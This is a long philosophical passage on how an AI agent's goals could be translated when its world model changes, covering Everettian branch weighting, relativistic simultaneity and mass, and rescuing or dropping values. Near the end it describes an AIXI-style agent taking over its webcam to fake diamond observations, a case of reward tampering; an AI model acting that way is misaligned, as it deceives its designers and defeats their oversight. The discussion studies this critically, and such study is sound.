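Even if an agent has found the atoms in its quantum model and can tell which arrangements of them are diamonds, its state vector may contain several outcomes at once. In the textbook account, measurement makes one outcome real and the others vanish. Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that none of them vanish. When an observer measures a particle in a superposition of "up" and "down", the observer becomes entangled with it, as the air did with the dust grain. The state vector then has one part in which the observer sees "up" and another in which the observer sees "down". Because of decoherence, each part develops like an ordinary world, and Everettians call these parts branches. A branch's weight is the squared size of its coefficient in the state vector. The textbook account uses the Born rule, which treats this same number as the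 outcome's probability.

Wallace (2026) argues in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* that no other reading of quantum mechanics accounts for the full range of its confirmed predictions. Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue in *Against Many Worlds* that the Everett picture can't account for the Born rule, and therefore can't account for those predictions either. An agent that adopted the Everett picture would have to decide what its goal meant there, because a classical utility function ranks single outcomes and gambles in which only one outcome will occur, not sets of outcomes that all exist.

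### Four ways to value a set of branches

Suppose the goal is that a diamond exists, so U is 1 if there is a diamond and 0 if there isn't. The agent can press one of two buttons, and for simplicity each button produces exactly two branches. The left button produces a branch with a diamond, with weight 0.9, and a branch without one, with weight 0.1. The right button reverses these weights.

| Way of valuing the branches | Left button | Right button |
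|---|---|---|
| Average of U, using the weights | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share of branches with a diamond | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 if at least one branch has a diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average, minus a penalty for inequality | 0.855 | 0.055 |

The penalty in the last row is half the variance, where the variance is the weighted average of the squared distance from the mean. It is 0.09 for both buttons.

An agent that expected only one outcome would press the left button, because a 0.9 chance of a diamond is better than a 0.1 chance. The first and last rules lead to the same choice, and the other two leave the agent indifferent.

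The third rule best fits the literal meaning of "a diamond exists", but it makes the goal trivial. The physicist David Deutsch notes in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions* (1999) that realistic quantum states contain vast numbers of very small components. Almost anything physically possible therefore happens in some branch, and the goal is satisfied before the agent does anything. If the goal instead requires a diamond in every branch, almost no action could achieve it.

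Counting branches gives the agent a strange way to improve its score. It could press the right button and then, wherever a diamond appeared, measure ten unrelated particles with two possible results each. This would produce 1,024 branches with a diamond and leave one without. The share of branches with a diamond would rise from a half to 99.9%, but their total weight would still be 0.1.

The penalty for inequality is harder to detect. If all that matters is whether a diamond exists, any penalty up to the full variance ranks options in the same order as the plain average, so it never changes the agent's choices. The two rules can lead to different choices when a goal has degrees. Suppose U is the number of diamonds, and the agent can have one diamond in every branch, or two diamonds in branches with weight 0.7 and none in the rest. The plain averages are 1 and 1.4, which favors the second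 option. With a penalty of half the variance, the values are 1 and 0.98, which favors the first. The penalty expresses a concern about how the branches compare with each other, which is different from ordinary caution about risk, because U would already reflect that caution by valuing a second diamond less than the first.

The matching conditions favour the plain average if the old model already used the Born probabilities. Suppose the old model gave the left button a 0.9 chance of producing a diamond. Pressing the button in the new model and then translating the result must give the same chance, so φ must send the new state to "diamond" with probability 0.9. Counting would make this probability 1/2, and the "at least one" rule would make it 1. A designer who only wants the agent to keep choosing as before should therefore use the plain average. Deutsch and Wallace make the stronger claim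 that any other way of choosing would be irrational.

### The argument that rational agents must use the weights

Deutsch considers games that pay whatever value a measurement gives. Suppose a game pays 2 or 6, with equal weights, and is worth V to the player. Deutsch assumes that adding a fixed amount to every payoff adds the same amount to the game's value. If we subtract 8 from both payoffs, the game pays −6 or −2 and is worth V − 8. The banker, who loses whatever the player wins, has these same payoffs in the original game, and Deutsch assumes that the banker's side is worth −V. So V − 8 = −V, and V is 4, the average of the two payoffs.

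The reduced game and the banker's game attach the two losses to opposite results, and the argument treats this as irrelevant when the weights are equal. Barnum, Caves and colleagues objected in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* (1999) that the derivation relies on hidden assumptions about probability. Wallace replied in *Everettian Rationality* that the flaw they found disappears if the proof explicitly assumes the Everett picture. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) also finds unstated assumptions in the derivation, including non-contextuality, which means that the probability of a result doesn't depend on what else one measures at the same time.

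Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, then set out the assumptions in full. The main ones are:

- **Ordering:** the agent can compare any two actions, and its preferences don't go round in circles.
- **Diachronic consistency:** if the agent's successors in every branch would prefer one way of continuing to another, the agent prefers it now.
- **Branching indifference:** the agent doesn't mind extra branching that leaves all the rewards unchanged.
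- **State supervenience:** the agent's preferences depend only on the physical state that an action produces in its own branch, however the action is described.
- **Continuity:** a small enough change to the actions doesn't reverse a preference between them.

The agent must also be indifferent to microscopic differences it cannot practically control. Further axioms concern which actions are available. One allows the agent to erase the record of a measurement after receiving its reward.

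The proof begins with two bets on a particle for which "up" and "down" have equal weights. The first bet gives the agent a diamond if the result is up, and the second does so if it is down. Suppose the agent's successors then erase the record of the result. Both bets now leave the same state, with a diamond at weight 1/2 and none at weight 1/2, so by state supervenience they are equally good. The successors are indifferent to the erasure because it doesn't change their rewards. By diachronic consistency, the original agent is indifferent to it too, so the bets are equally good even without the erasure.

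The next step, which is the main one, covers unequal weights. Suppose the agent presses the left button, and its successor in the diamond branch measures a particle with nine equally weighted results. The branch of weight 0.9 divides into nine branches of weight 0.1, so there are now ten equally weighted branches, nine of which have a diamond. The extra measurement changes nobody's reward, so it makes no difference to the successor or to the original agent. Pressing the left button is therefore exactly as good as a bet with ten equally weighted results, nine of which bring a diamond. In general, two actions are equally good if they give each reward the same total weight.

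The rest is standard decision theory. A flawed diamond has utility 0.7 if the agent is indifferent between having it in every branch and having a perfect diamond in branches of total weight 0.7 and nothing in the others. Replacing each reward with its equivalent bet turns any action into a simple bet on a perfect diamond, and the agent should prefer the action that yields a perfect diamond in branches of greater total weight.

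This result is stronger than its single-world counterpart. The classical theorem shows that a rational agent bets as if it had some set of probabilities, but those could include a 99% chance that a fair-looking coin lands heads. Under Wallace's theorem, a rational agent that knows the weights must bet as if they were its probabilities.

### Why the number of branches can't guide a choice

Someone who wants to count branches will reject branching indifference, because it seems natural to weight all branches equally if they contain equally real successors. Under equal weighting, adding a measurement in the diamond branch would raise the value of the left button from 1/2 to 2/3, although no successor gains anything from the measurement.

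Wallace's main reply is that the number of branches isn't well defined. Dividing the world into branches requires choosing a scale, and a world with 100 branches at one scale may have 10,000 at a finer one. The ratio of branches with a diamond to branches without one can also change with the scale.

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, gives three reasons why the number of branches is not well defined. First, decoherence picks out the branches only approximately, and slightly different axes can give very different numbers of branches while hardly changing the weights. Second, there is no exact answer to how finely to divide the branches. Third, branching usually happens continuously, as when the surroundings record an object's position, rather than in separate steps that one could count.

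Some still defend branch counting. Khawaja argues in *Conquering Mount Everett* for a counting rule on the grounds of accuracy, and denies that vagueness in the number of branches makes the rule incoherent. *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics* uses decoherence to define ratios of branch numbers without an arbitrary choice of scale, and these ratios agree with the Born rule. If that method is right, a goal based on counting branches would agree with one based on their weights.

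Even if nobody can count branches, it doesn't follow that their weights are what matters. The philosopher David Albert's chapter *Probability in the Everett picture* (2010), which criticises the approach, proposes a deliberately silly rule that multiplies each branch's weight by the agent's body mass in that branch, because there is "more of him" where he is fatter. Wallace answers that the rule breaks diachronic consistency. The agent would want its successors to gain mass in good branches and lose it in bad ones, but the successors wouldn't care about their mass, so the agent might have to hire people to enforce their diets.

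This is a good reply to Albert's rule, which sets the agent against its own successors for no reason, but it is less convincing against an agent that cares about how its branches compare.

### Preferences about the whole set of branches

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, argues that the Everett picture gives agents something new to care about, the whole set of branches. Decision theory normally lets agents care about anything real, or as Price puts it, "Where goes ontology, there a possible preference." If an agent already prefers some sets of branches to others, a theorem about maximising a weighted average within branches doesn't show that the preference is irrational.

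Price imagines losing a leg to a shark. Surgeons offer to copy his remaining leg and attach the copy, with a small risk that he will lose both legs or die. He thinks it reasonable to accept. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs. This seems much worse, because the operation now certainly harms someone instead of only putting Price at risk. It doesn't seem to help if the other ward is in a branch of very low weight.

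In a single world, people can give little weight to an unlikely victim because they are confident that the victim won't exist. Price calls this the link between credence and existence. In the Everett picture, the victim exists whatever the weight, so the link is missing. Price concludes that nobody has explained why low weight should make suffering matter less.

He suggests other principles an agent might reasonably adopt. It might refuse to let any successor fall below some minimum in exchange for modest gains to others. It might treat every outcome that occurs as deserving its attention, without assigning them numerical weights. This doesn't require counting branches, so the argument that their number is undefined doesn't apply.

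Wallace thinks a suitable utility function can capture much of what Price wants. An agent can assign bad outcomes much lower utility than it used to, and will then accept fewer bets that make some successors suffer for the benefit of others. If it refuses to accept a terrible outcome however small its weight, it violates continuity unless its utilities can be infinite. This refusal would also give little guidance, since almost any action leads to disaster in some branch.

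A penalty for inequality is different because no utility function applied separately to each branch can represent it. In the earlier choice between one diamond in every branch and two diamonds in branches of total weight 0.7, an agent with this penalty prefers the single diamond, by 1 to 0.98. Now suppose a measurement first creates two branches of weight 1/2. One already has two diamonds, and the agent's successor in the other faces the same choice. If the successor considers only its own branch, it takes the single diamond. But the original agent, considering both branches, values that choice at 1.375 and the alternative at 1.445, so it would want to stop its successor from taking the single diamond.

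Wallace thinks that if this sort of conflict between an agent and its successors were widespread, the agent could hardly act at all, because acting on a plan takes time and agents branch constantly.

Price could reply that the successor might share the original agent's concern for the whole set. Both would then prefer the gamble. But the successor's preference would depend on what exists in a branch it can't affect, whereas state supervenience allows it to depend only on the state of its own branch. The axioms therefore exclude a consistent concern for the whole set without showing that it is incoherent. This supports Price's complaint that the proof assumes utilities belong to single branches.

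### Weights as a measure of care

Greaves accepts that an agent should consider all its successors, but argues that it should still use the weights. Greaves rejects some Everettians' view that someone about to make a measurement should feel uncertain about which result she will see. If Alice knows the state and accepts the theory, she knows that one successor will see "up" and another "down", and there is no further fact about which of them will be her. Since the weights can't measure her ignorance, Greaves interprets them as how much she cares about each branch.

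For example, Alice might have to decide whether to sign a form. If she signs, one successor will get chocolate and the other will have to eat olives, which she hates. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. She has to weigh her successors' interests against each other, rather than guess which one she will be.

This interpretation makes measurement neutrality, an assumption of the early proofs, harder to defend. Measurement neutrality means that the agent doesn't care how someone measures a quantity as long as the same results bring the same rewards. But different methods can produce different patterns of branching, and an agent that cares about its successors might have a reason to mind, while an agent that is only waiting to learn a result seems to have none. In Wallace's later proof, measurement neutrality follows from the other axioms, so the dispute is instead about two of those axioms,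 branching indifference and state supervenience.

Greaves therefore treats caring by weight as close to a basic principle. She compares it with caring about one's own future. If a person's future self is only someone with the right causal and psychological connections to the present self, it is hard to give a further reason why those connections should matter, but people care about their futures anyway.

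She adds that it is hard to find another systematic rule that survives small changes in how one divides the branches. An agent could rank whole sets of branches arbitrarily without contradicting itself, but the same is true of people ranking ordinary gambles, and some of those rankings are still irrational under decision theory.

Greaves makes a good case that caring by weight is reasonable, but a weaker case that every rational agent must do it, which is what Deutsch and Wallace set out to prove. A concern for equality between successors isn't arbitrary the way a random ranking is.

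### Whether the argument assumes what it sets out to prove

Adlam and Barandes ask why anyone should be rational in Wallace's sense. An Everettian can't give the usual answer, that rational choices make success more likely, before deriving a notion of likelihood. Some branches will contain people who ignore all sensible advice and prosper, whom Adlam and Barandes call "Costanza agents" after the *Seinfeld* character who succeeds by doing the opposite of what his instincts tell him. Dismissing these agents as improbable would assume the notion of likelihood that the Everettian is trying to derive.

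The same difficulty affects the argument that anyone who ignores the Born rule will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. In some branches, the opponent behaves so strangely that the loss never happens. Adlam and Barandes point out that the loss is guaranteed only if one can already neglect those branches.

Wallace earlier answered a similar objection by arguing that a good policy can mislead a few people. Suppose a government says that it watches one person in ten million, chosen at random, and critics say that it watches far more. Anyone who discovers they are being watched should conclude that the government is probably lying. If it is telling the truth, five or six people in Britain will reach the wrong conclusion, but reasoning this way is still a sensible policy. The example works because so few people are misled. With branches, one can only say that the misled successors have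 little total weight, and whether that makes them less important is the point in dispute.

Another charge of circularity concerns decoherence. Branches never separate perfectly, so one has to neglect some very small interference terms. If one neglects them because they are improbable, the derivation uses the Born rule to obtain the branches from which it then derives that rule. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) raises this worry about Wallace's proof, and *Incoherent?* (2025) agrees that an argument of this form would be circular. Steeger and Read (2026), in *Everettian chance in no uncertain terms*, try to avoid the problem by starting from what Everettians should regard as certain, namely the conditions under which branches are isolated from each other.

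Other recent work defends the weights without deriving them from rational choice. *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) derives them by requiring that they stay consistent when one divides the records of outcomes more finely. Because this derivation doesn't appeal to betting or preferences, it doesn't show that an agent should care about its successors in proportion to the weights. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) responds to Adlam and Barandes by treating the Born rule as a postulate that scientists can test against their records. Theories with a single random outcome also postulate a probability law, so on this view an Everettian who does the same is no worse off.

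The circularity objection matters less for an agent that is translating an existing goal. Deutsch and Wallace need an argument that would persuade someone who starts with no view about the weights. An agent that has always ranked its options by Born probabilities already uses the weights to guide its actions, so it needs only a reason to continue or to stop.

### What past choices leave open

Wallace points out that an Everettian who follows the Born rule makes the same choices between bets as someone who believes in one world and uses the Born probabilities, so their bets cannot show which of them believes in other branches. If the agent's past choices followed the Born probabilities, it can keep making the same choices only if it ranks actions by the Born-weighted average of its old utilities, or by a measure that always gives the same order. This excludes counting branches and the "at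 least one" rule.

Those choices didn't express a view about sets of outcomes that all exist. If the Everett picture is right, the agent was choosing between such sets all along, but it thought that only one outcome in each would be real. Similarly, Price's patient could accept an operation that he thought carried only a small risk, then refuse it on learning that it would certainly leave someone without legs. This would not be inconsistent, because he had agreed only to a risk.

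Wallace's theory lets an agent change its utilities when it learns about the other branches, because the theorem fixes only how the agent combines its utilities across branches. Wallace himself feels no inclination to change his own. A preference for variety between branches raises the same issue. Wallace discusses Adam Elga's example of a student who prefers physics to history but would most like to study physics in half of the branches and history in the other half. He replies that the successor who gets history would have a reason to switch to physics, unless studying history as part of this plan is a different and better outcome than simply studying history. The student's earlier preference for physics over history doesn't settle whether it is.

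Lotteries raise a similar problem. Someone who has never bought a ticket has shown that a tiny chance of a fortune isn't worth the price to them. In the Everett picture, if a quantum process draws the numbers, buying a ticket guarantees that one of the buyer's successors will be rich, at a trivial cost to the others. Price thinks an Everettian might reasonably want that. The person refused tickets while expecting to have only one future, so their refusals don't settle whether they would want a ticket if they expected every outcome to occur.

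## The view that some goals have no counterpart and must be rebuilt

An agent that wants diamonds and comes to accept the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics still has diamonds in its model, and only has to decide how to value many branches. Other changes of model remove what the goal was about. No translation of the goal can then be right, so the agent has to redefine its goal or abandon it.

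### Two lamps that flash at the same moment

Suppose an agent with a Newtonian model wants two lamps, 300 metres apart, to flash at the same moment. In that model every event has a single time, so U is 1 if the two flashes have the same time and 0 otherwise. The agent then learns special relativity, in which the time between two events depends on how the observer is moving. If two flashes are a time Δt and a distance Δx apart for one observer, then for another observer, moving at speed v along the line between them, the time difference is

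Δt′ = (Δt − vΔx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. Suppose the flashes are simultaneous for someone standing beside the lamps, so Δt is 0. For an observer moving at 0.6 of the speed of light, vΔx/c² is 0.6 microseconds and the square root is 0.8. The flashes are therefore 0.75 microseconds apart, and the lamp ahead of the observer flashes first.

One might hope to find some other relation in the new model that is the same for every observer and could replace the old one. But the old relation had three features that no relation between distant events in special relativity can combine:

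- It was the same for all observers.
- If A was simultaneous with B, and B with C, then A was simultaneous with C.
- It never held between two events if one could have caused the other.

To see why, let A be the first lamp's flash and B the second's, and suppose a relation with all three features holds between them. Take an event C that is simultaneous with A and 300 metres ahead of it for the moving observer. The two observers are equivalent in relativity, so the relation must also hold between A and C. The second feature implies that it holds between B and C as well. But for someone beside the lamps, C happens 75 metres beyond the second lamp and 0.75 microseconds after its flash. Something travelling at a third of the speed of light could reach C from B, so B could have caused C, which contradicts the third feature. The same argument works for any distance.

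At least five repairs are possible. One uses the cosmic background radiation, the faint microwaves left over from the early universe. An observer at rest relative to this radiation sees it as almost equally bright in every direction. The solar system moves at about 370 kilometres a second relative to it.

| Repaired goal | Delay that counts as success, timed beside the lamps |
|---|---|
| The flashes are simultaneous for someone beside the lamps | None |
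| They are simultaneous for the agent, which is moving at 0.6 of the speed of light | 0.6 microseconds, with the lamp ahead of the agent flashing second |
| They are simultaneous for an observer at rest relative to the background radiation | Up to about 1.2 nanoseconds, depending on the direction of the line between the lamps |
| Neither flash could have influenced the other | Anything under 1 microsecond |
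| The agent no longer cares about the timing | Any delay at all |

The first repair, which looks the most natural, amounts to requiring that both flashes reach a detector halfway between the lamps at the same time. All observers agree on whether they do, but the repair has no clear meaning if the lamps are on two spacecraft moving relative to each other. The fourth repair would suit a designer who wanted two people to signal their votes before either could learn of the other's. The choice of repair depends on why someone wanted the flashes to be simultaneous, and the old utility function doesn't record that.

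For most purposes the choice hardly matters. Observers whose speeds differ by 30 metres a second disagree by about a tenth of a trillionth of a second. If the lamps stay on for more than a microsecond, every observer will find a moment when both are lit. The goal has no exact counterpart, but it has many approximate ones that differ only for very short flashes or very fast observers.

### Mass and its two successors

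Newton's "mass" has two possible successors in relativity. In Newton's physics, a body's mass is the same for all observers and also equals its momentum divided by its velocity. In relativity, these properties belong to different quantities. The body's rest mass, or proper mass, is the same for all observers. Its momentum divided by its velocity is its relativistic mass, which equals the rest mass divided by √(1 − v²/c²) and so grows with the body's speed.

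The philosopher Hartry Field discussed the case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reference* (1998), Field held that no fact settles which of the two quantities Newtonians were referring to, so we should say that their word "partially referred" to both.

Suppose an agent's goal is to make a one-kilogram steel block as massive as possible. It should add steel whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass. But it has a reason to launch the block at 0.6 times the speed of light only if "mass" means relativistic mass, because that speed would raise the block's relativistic mass to 1.25 kilograms and leave its rest mass unchanged.

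Physicists had some freedom in choosing which quantity to call "mass". Petkov notes in *On Relativistic Mass* that Einstein defined two relativistic masses in 1905 but later avoided the idea. In a passage whose translation is in dispute, Einstein advised using only rest mass because he saw no clear way to define relativistic mass. This is a good reason for physicists to reserve the word for rest mass, but it doesn't show which quantity an agent that used to want mass should want now.

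Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, thought such failures were common. Quine had argued that many translations fit everything speakers are disposed to say. Kuhn replies in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that often none does. He calls two theories incommensurable if no common language can fully express both. One reason is that people learn scientific terms in groups, together with the laws that connect them. Some students might learn "mass" from the law that force equals mass times acceleration, and then discover the law of gravity by experiment. Others might learn it from the law of gravity and discover the law of acceleration by experiment. The two groups would agree on every measurement until an observation contradicted the theory. Then each would want to revise the law that the other had learned as part of the word's meaning. Similarly, two agents could share a goal about mass for years and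 then carry it over to different quantities.

A new theory can also sort the same objects into different kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the example of "planet", which included the Sun but not the Earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, and the Earth but not the Sun in Copernicus's. Someone whose goal was to observe every planet would have to decide whether to keep the old list or adopt the new one.

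Kuhn thinks people with incommensurable theories can still understand each other, because they can learn the other theory as a second language even if they can't translate it into their own. That is enough for a historian, but an agent has to rank the outcomes that its new model predicts, and it can't do that just by understanding the old model.

Norton (2010) argues in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* that reference is often more stable than Kuhn thought. If a bag of five-gram coins weighs 51 grams, we conclude that it holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Similarly, a word can keep its referent when a theory changes if the world contains nothing else close enough for it to refer to. For example, people who disagreed about whether the Earth moved were still talking about the same planet.

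Norton applies this argument to mass too, since both theories assign the Moon practically the same mass. It works less well for mass than for the Earth, because relativity contains two quantities close to Newton's mass, rest mass and relativistic mass. For the Moon, as seen from the Earth, they differ by only about six parts in a trillion, which explains why the old word worked so well. But they diverge at high speeds, so both remain candidate translations for an agent that can move things very fast.

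### A goal that outlives its world

An agent may also keep pursuing a goal that has no counterpart. Arbital's atoms-only agent, which believes the quantum world is a simulation and pursues diamonds outside it, never has to translate its goal. It can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical atoms, so its utility function always returns a number and the agent gets no sign that anything has gone wrong.

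Allowing the agent to believe in quantum physics would not be enough to fix this. Suppose it gives probability p to universes of classical atoms, and assigns every outcome in any other kind of universe the same utility, k. The expected utility of an action is then

p × (expected diamond in atomic universes) + (1 − p) × k

The second term is the same for every action, so only the first affects the agent's choices, even if p is one in a billion. An agent that is certain the world consists of classical atoms therefore behaves just like one that doubts it but is indifferent to what happens otherwise. Arbital concludes that the atoms-only agent in effect cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon atoms.

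The simplest way to drop a goal is to assign the same utility to every outcome in worlds where the goal has no counterpart, but the goal can still affect decisions if other worlds remain possible. A man who has spent years trying to placate a ghost in his attic might become indifferent between all outcomes without a ghost. If he cared about nothing else, a one-in-a-million chance that the ghost was real would still determine everything he did. If he had other goals, they would usually outweigh that chance. To give up the goal completely, he would have to stop caring about the ghost even if it existed.

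*Ontological crisis in humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) describes a different kind of failure. A household robot collects spare change using a model of everyday objects with shapes and colours. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function takes a list of objects as input, so it returns an error when it receives something else, and the robot stops working. This seems the safer failure, because the owner can see that something is wrong.

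### The case for rescuing values

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends the default rule that when something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should value the second thing as we valued the first. In its example, people value warmth for its own sake, not just for how it feels. When they picture particles in disordered motion, they feel none of their usual fondness for warmth, and some conclude in despair that heat doesn't exist.

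Arbital replies that this conclusion combines the fact that heat is not one of the basic ingredients of physics with the value judgement that only basic ingredients can be worth caring about. Nothing in physics supports that judgement. A sock consists of woven threads, and nobody thinks this makes socks unreal. Our emotions respond to the picture of the world we were born with, so it would be strange to expect it to match the lowest level of physics. If things had to appear at that level to be worth caring about, almost everything people care about would be worthless.

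The article then asks whether consistency alone could show that rescuing is right. It compares three agents:

- The first is confused. It has feelings about warmth, doesn't know what to make of the discovery, and wants to resolve the tension.
- The second has erased all its feelings about warmth and doesn't want them back.
- The third values the disordered motion of particles as it used to value warmth.

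The second and third agents are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other. The confused agent could become either, so a desire for consistency gives it no reason to prefer one. Arbital admits this and argues for becoming the third agent by appealing to intuitions the confused agent already has, in particular that it would not be sensible to end up caring about nothing.

This is a reasonable argument to put to a person, but it doesn't apply to the atoms-only agent, which has no confused feelings to appeal to. That agent is already consistent and has no reason to want the repair. The argument can only persuade the designers to build a different agent.

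Arbital also suggests testing a rescue by asking what one would have valued if one had always known the truth. Someone who grew up with relativity would probably take "at the same moment" to mean simultaneous for a person standing beside the lamps, and would feel no loss. The default rule does not apply here, because simultaneity doesn't turn out to consist of anything, but the test still gives a plausible answer.

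Even the example of heat requires some choices. A lukewarm lake contains far more disordered motion than a cup of boiling tea. An agent that valued the total amount would prefer the lake, while one that valued high temperatures would prefer the tea. Norton adds that equating temperature with the average energy of motion works only in special cases and can't be applied to heat radiation. Arbital mentions people who value the "heat" of chilli peppers along with that of a fireplace. They could keep valuing both as two kinds of warm thing, or decide that they had been wrong to group them together. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes writers for usually picking examples in which the right answer seems fairly obvious.

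Another question is how much of a person's outlook to rescue. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and built a moral theory on the value of caloric. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, they could value the closest thing to it in the new physics, perhaps electricity, or stop caring about warmth. The Arbital article instead recommends going back to the feeling about warmth that came before the mistaken theory and attaching it to the new physics. It recommends the same approach for someone who identified goodness with God's will and has stopped believing in God.

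But going back can also lose something valuable. Arbital notes that Christian beliefs about souls helped inspire opposition to slavery. Someone who now rejects those beliefs would not want to discard the principle that all people have rights and start again from the feelings of an infant. The article leaves open which explicit moral theories to keep. It considers letting one person look at the results of each policy and veto any that seem horrifying. But it counters that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified at how little later people valued a glorious death in battle, and might have vetoed a change that we think was for the better.

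### The case for dropping or revising values

Wei Dai doubts that a rescue is always possible. We ordinarily divide the world into ourselves, other people and "dumb matter", and our values seem to apply to these categories. For example, we treat pain like a label attached to a person, but a list of particles and their positions contains no such label. According to Wei Dai, people avoid the problem by keeping the everyday model and using physics only for particular calculations. This works now but may fail in a future with many copies of one person, or with group minds without clear boundaries between individuals.

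Wei Dai raises the possibility that no translation of people's values is principled enough to satisfy them, because many people will not accept an arbitrary one and the everyday model is a jumble that evolution put together. In that case no solution would be acceptable, and nihilism, the view that nothing matters, would be a legitimate response. Dai allows that it may be too early to despair.

One reader replied that the problem has too many solutions rather than too few, because requiring the robot to keep collecting change in its original surroundings still leaves much of the translation open. This is compatible with the view that the goal has no counterpart, since many translations may fit the old cases while none meets the further demand that the choice not be arbitrary. Someone could escape nihilism by relaxing that demand, as people often do when they have to draw a line somewhere,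 such as a voting age.

Other readers saw no crisis, and one remarked that learning about atoms had not made apples harder to eat. That is a fair reply for apples, which still exist in the new model. Another reader pointed out that things that aren't real, such as caloric and the ghost, are much harder to deal with than things that merely aren't fundamental, such as heat and apples.

LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example of such a crisis. Wei Dai thinks it is a mild one, because only God is removed, while self, other people and matter all remain. But a reader described a case in which it would be severe. Suppose a believer would never accept any increase in the chance of displeasing God for any other benefit. Almost every real choice slightly affects that chance, so the believer's other preferences would hardly ever have affected a decision.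 After losing their faith, the person would have to rely on preferences they had almost never used.

A goal may also have been incomplete before the change of model. In *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* (2019), Wei Dai suggests that our values return "I don't know" for some situations even in everyday terms, such as those involving enormous numbers of people. No map φ can fill these gaps, because U∘φ has no value at any new state that φ translates into one of these situations.

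The other problem in Wei Dai's post is that people's values may not all take the form of a utility function. People also act from habit, from rules, and from roles such as "academic" or "environmentalist". Someone who decides to judge actions only by their consequences may assume that their views about consequences cover everything they care about. Suppose they have always kept promises because they follow a rule, and have never thought of a broken promise as a bad outcome. If they translate only their views about outcomes, they will lose their concern for promises without deciding to drop it. A reader suggested choosing the simplest new way of making decisions that roughly reproduces the old choices, with important situations counting for more. This would preserve promise-keeping in familiar cases, but many goals can produce the same choices, which is the usual problem with inferring goals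 from behaviour.

Another reason to revise values is that the old concepts may have been bad. Kulveit (2025), in *Do not tile the lightcone with your confused ontology*, argues that AI systems don't need the human idea of a self tied to a single instance, but may acquire it because people shape them in their own image. People have one body and can't be copied, so it makes sense for them to fear death. A system that can run as many copies would gain little from the same fear and might suffer because of it. On this view, a faithful translation of "survive" would carry a human limitation over to a system that doesn't share it.

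According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Feyerabend objected to requiring a new scientific theory to explain everything its predecessor explained, because this favours established views over possible improvements. Requiring every new moral outlook to preserve the old one could similarly protect mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because experiments can sometimes show that a new theory is better, whereas any judgement that new values are better has to rely on some values. An agent free to revise any goal that seemed awkward in its new model might also revise the goals its designers cared about most.

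### How rebuilding a category settles questions of value

When a new model divides things into parts, it can reveal borderline cases that nobody had considered, and whoever rebuilds the old category has to decide whether to include them. In the diamond example, "carbon" could mean any nucleus with six protons, or only carbon-12, which also has six neutrons. About 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons. Under the narrower reading, about 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond would no longer count as diamond, because the atom itself or at least one of its four neighbours is carbon-13. This is a good reason to reject the narrower reading, since people were already calling these stones diamonds.

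Ordinary diamonds provide much less guidance about carbon-14, because they contain almost none. Carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,730 years. By then, only one atom in 32 in a carbon-14 diamond would still be carbon and have four carbon neighbours. These chemical facts are the same for everyone, so whether to use carbon-14 depends on the purpose. An agent that wanted as much diamond as possible today could use it, while one that wanted diamonds to last should avoid it. A jeweller would reject it because people shouldn't wear radioactive rings.

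Kuhn points out that chemists in 1750 thought of water as essentially liquid, so "H₂O", which also covers ice and steam, isn't an exact translation of their word "water". He also asks whether heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms contain an extra neutron, is really water. It would put out a fire just as well, but it is harmful to drink in large amounts, so an agent whose goal was to supply a town with drinking water should not count it as water.

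Chimpanzees are a borderline case, and whether to count them as people is a moral question. Arbital supposes that we know all the relevant facts about their brains and abilities, leaving only the question of whether to care about them as we care about people. If a programmer redefines "person" in terms of brains and abilities, which looks like routine maintenance of the model, the new definition will include or exclude chimpanzees and so settle the moral question, whether or not the programmer thought about them.

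A definition that allows for degrees doesn't avoid the decision. Suppose each human life counts as 1 and each chimpanzee's as w. An agent that can save one human or three chimpanzees will save the chimpanzees if w is greater than 1/3. Every value of w is a moral position, including those between 0, which excludes chimpanzees, and 1, which makes them equal to humans.

Arbital therefore suggests that the agent carry the category over to the clear cases, as if carbon-12 were the only kind of carbon, and separately recognise the borderline cases and leave them for the programmers to decide. This would limit how much is settled by accident in the translation, provided that the agent can tell which cases are borderline. It can't use the old model to identify them, because that model had no way to describe the difference between carbon-12 and carbon-14. The new model describes many such differences,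 most of which don't matter, so the agent would need some idea of what its programmers cared about to know which ones to ask about.

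## The view that goals should not be stated over the states of a model

Carbon-14 causes trouble for the diamond-making agent because the agent's utility function takes the states of its old model as input, and the new model has different states. Some researchers think goals should not be defined over states at all. They would define goals over something that survives a change of model, or have the agent learn goals from examples.

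### Goals over observations

An agent's possible observations stay the same when its model changes. If a utility function U is defined over sequences of observations, the model is needed only to predict which sequence each plan will produce. Two models that make the same predictions then give the same ranking of plans, whether there are many maps between their states or none, so the ambiguity in translating U does not arise.

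Arbital points out that Hutter's AIXI can maximise only functions of what it senses, so it can't be given the goal of maximising the amount of diamond, even if its best model represents every diamond nearby.

A designer could ask AIXI for pictures of diamonds. Suppose AIXI can either make a diamond, which its webcam will show with probability 0.95, or build a machine that takes over the webcam and plays a recording of a diamond, which will work with probability 0.999. It will build the machine. De Blanc rejects observation-based goals partly because an agent may try to manipulate the system that produces its reward. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) defines utility over observations and calls this perhaps its most philosophically questionable assumption.

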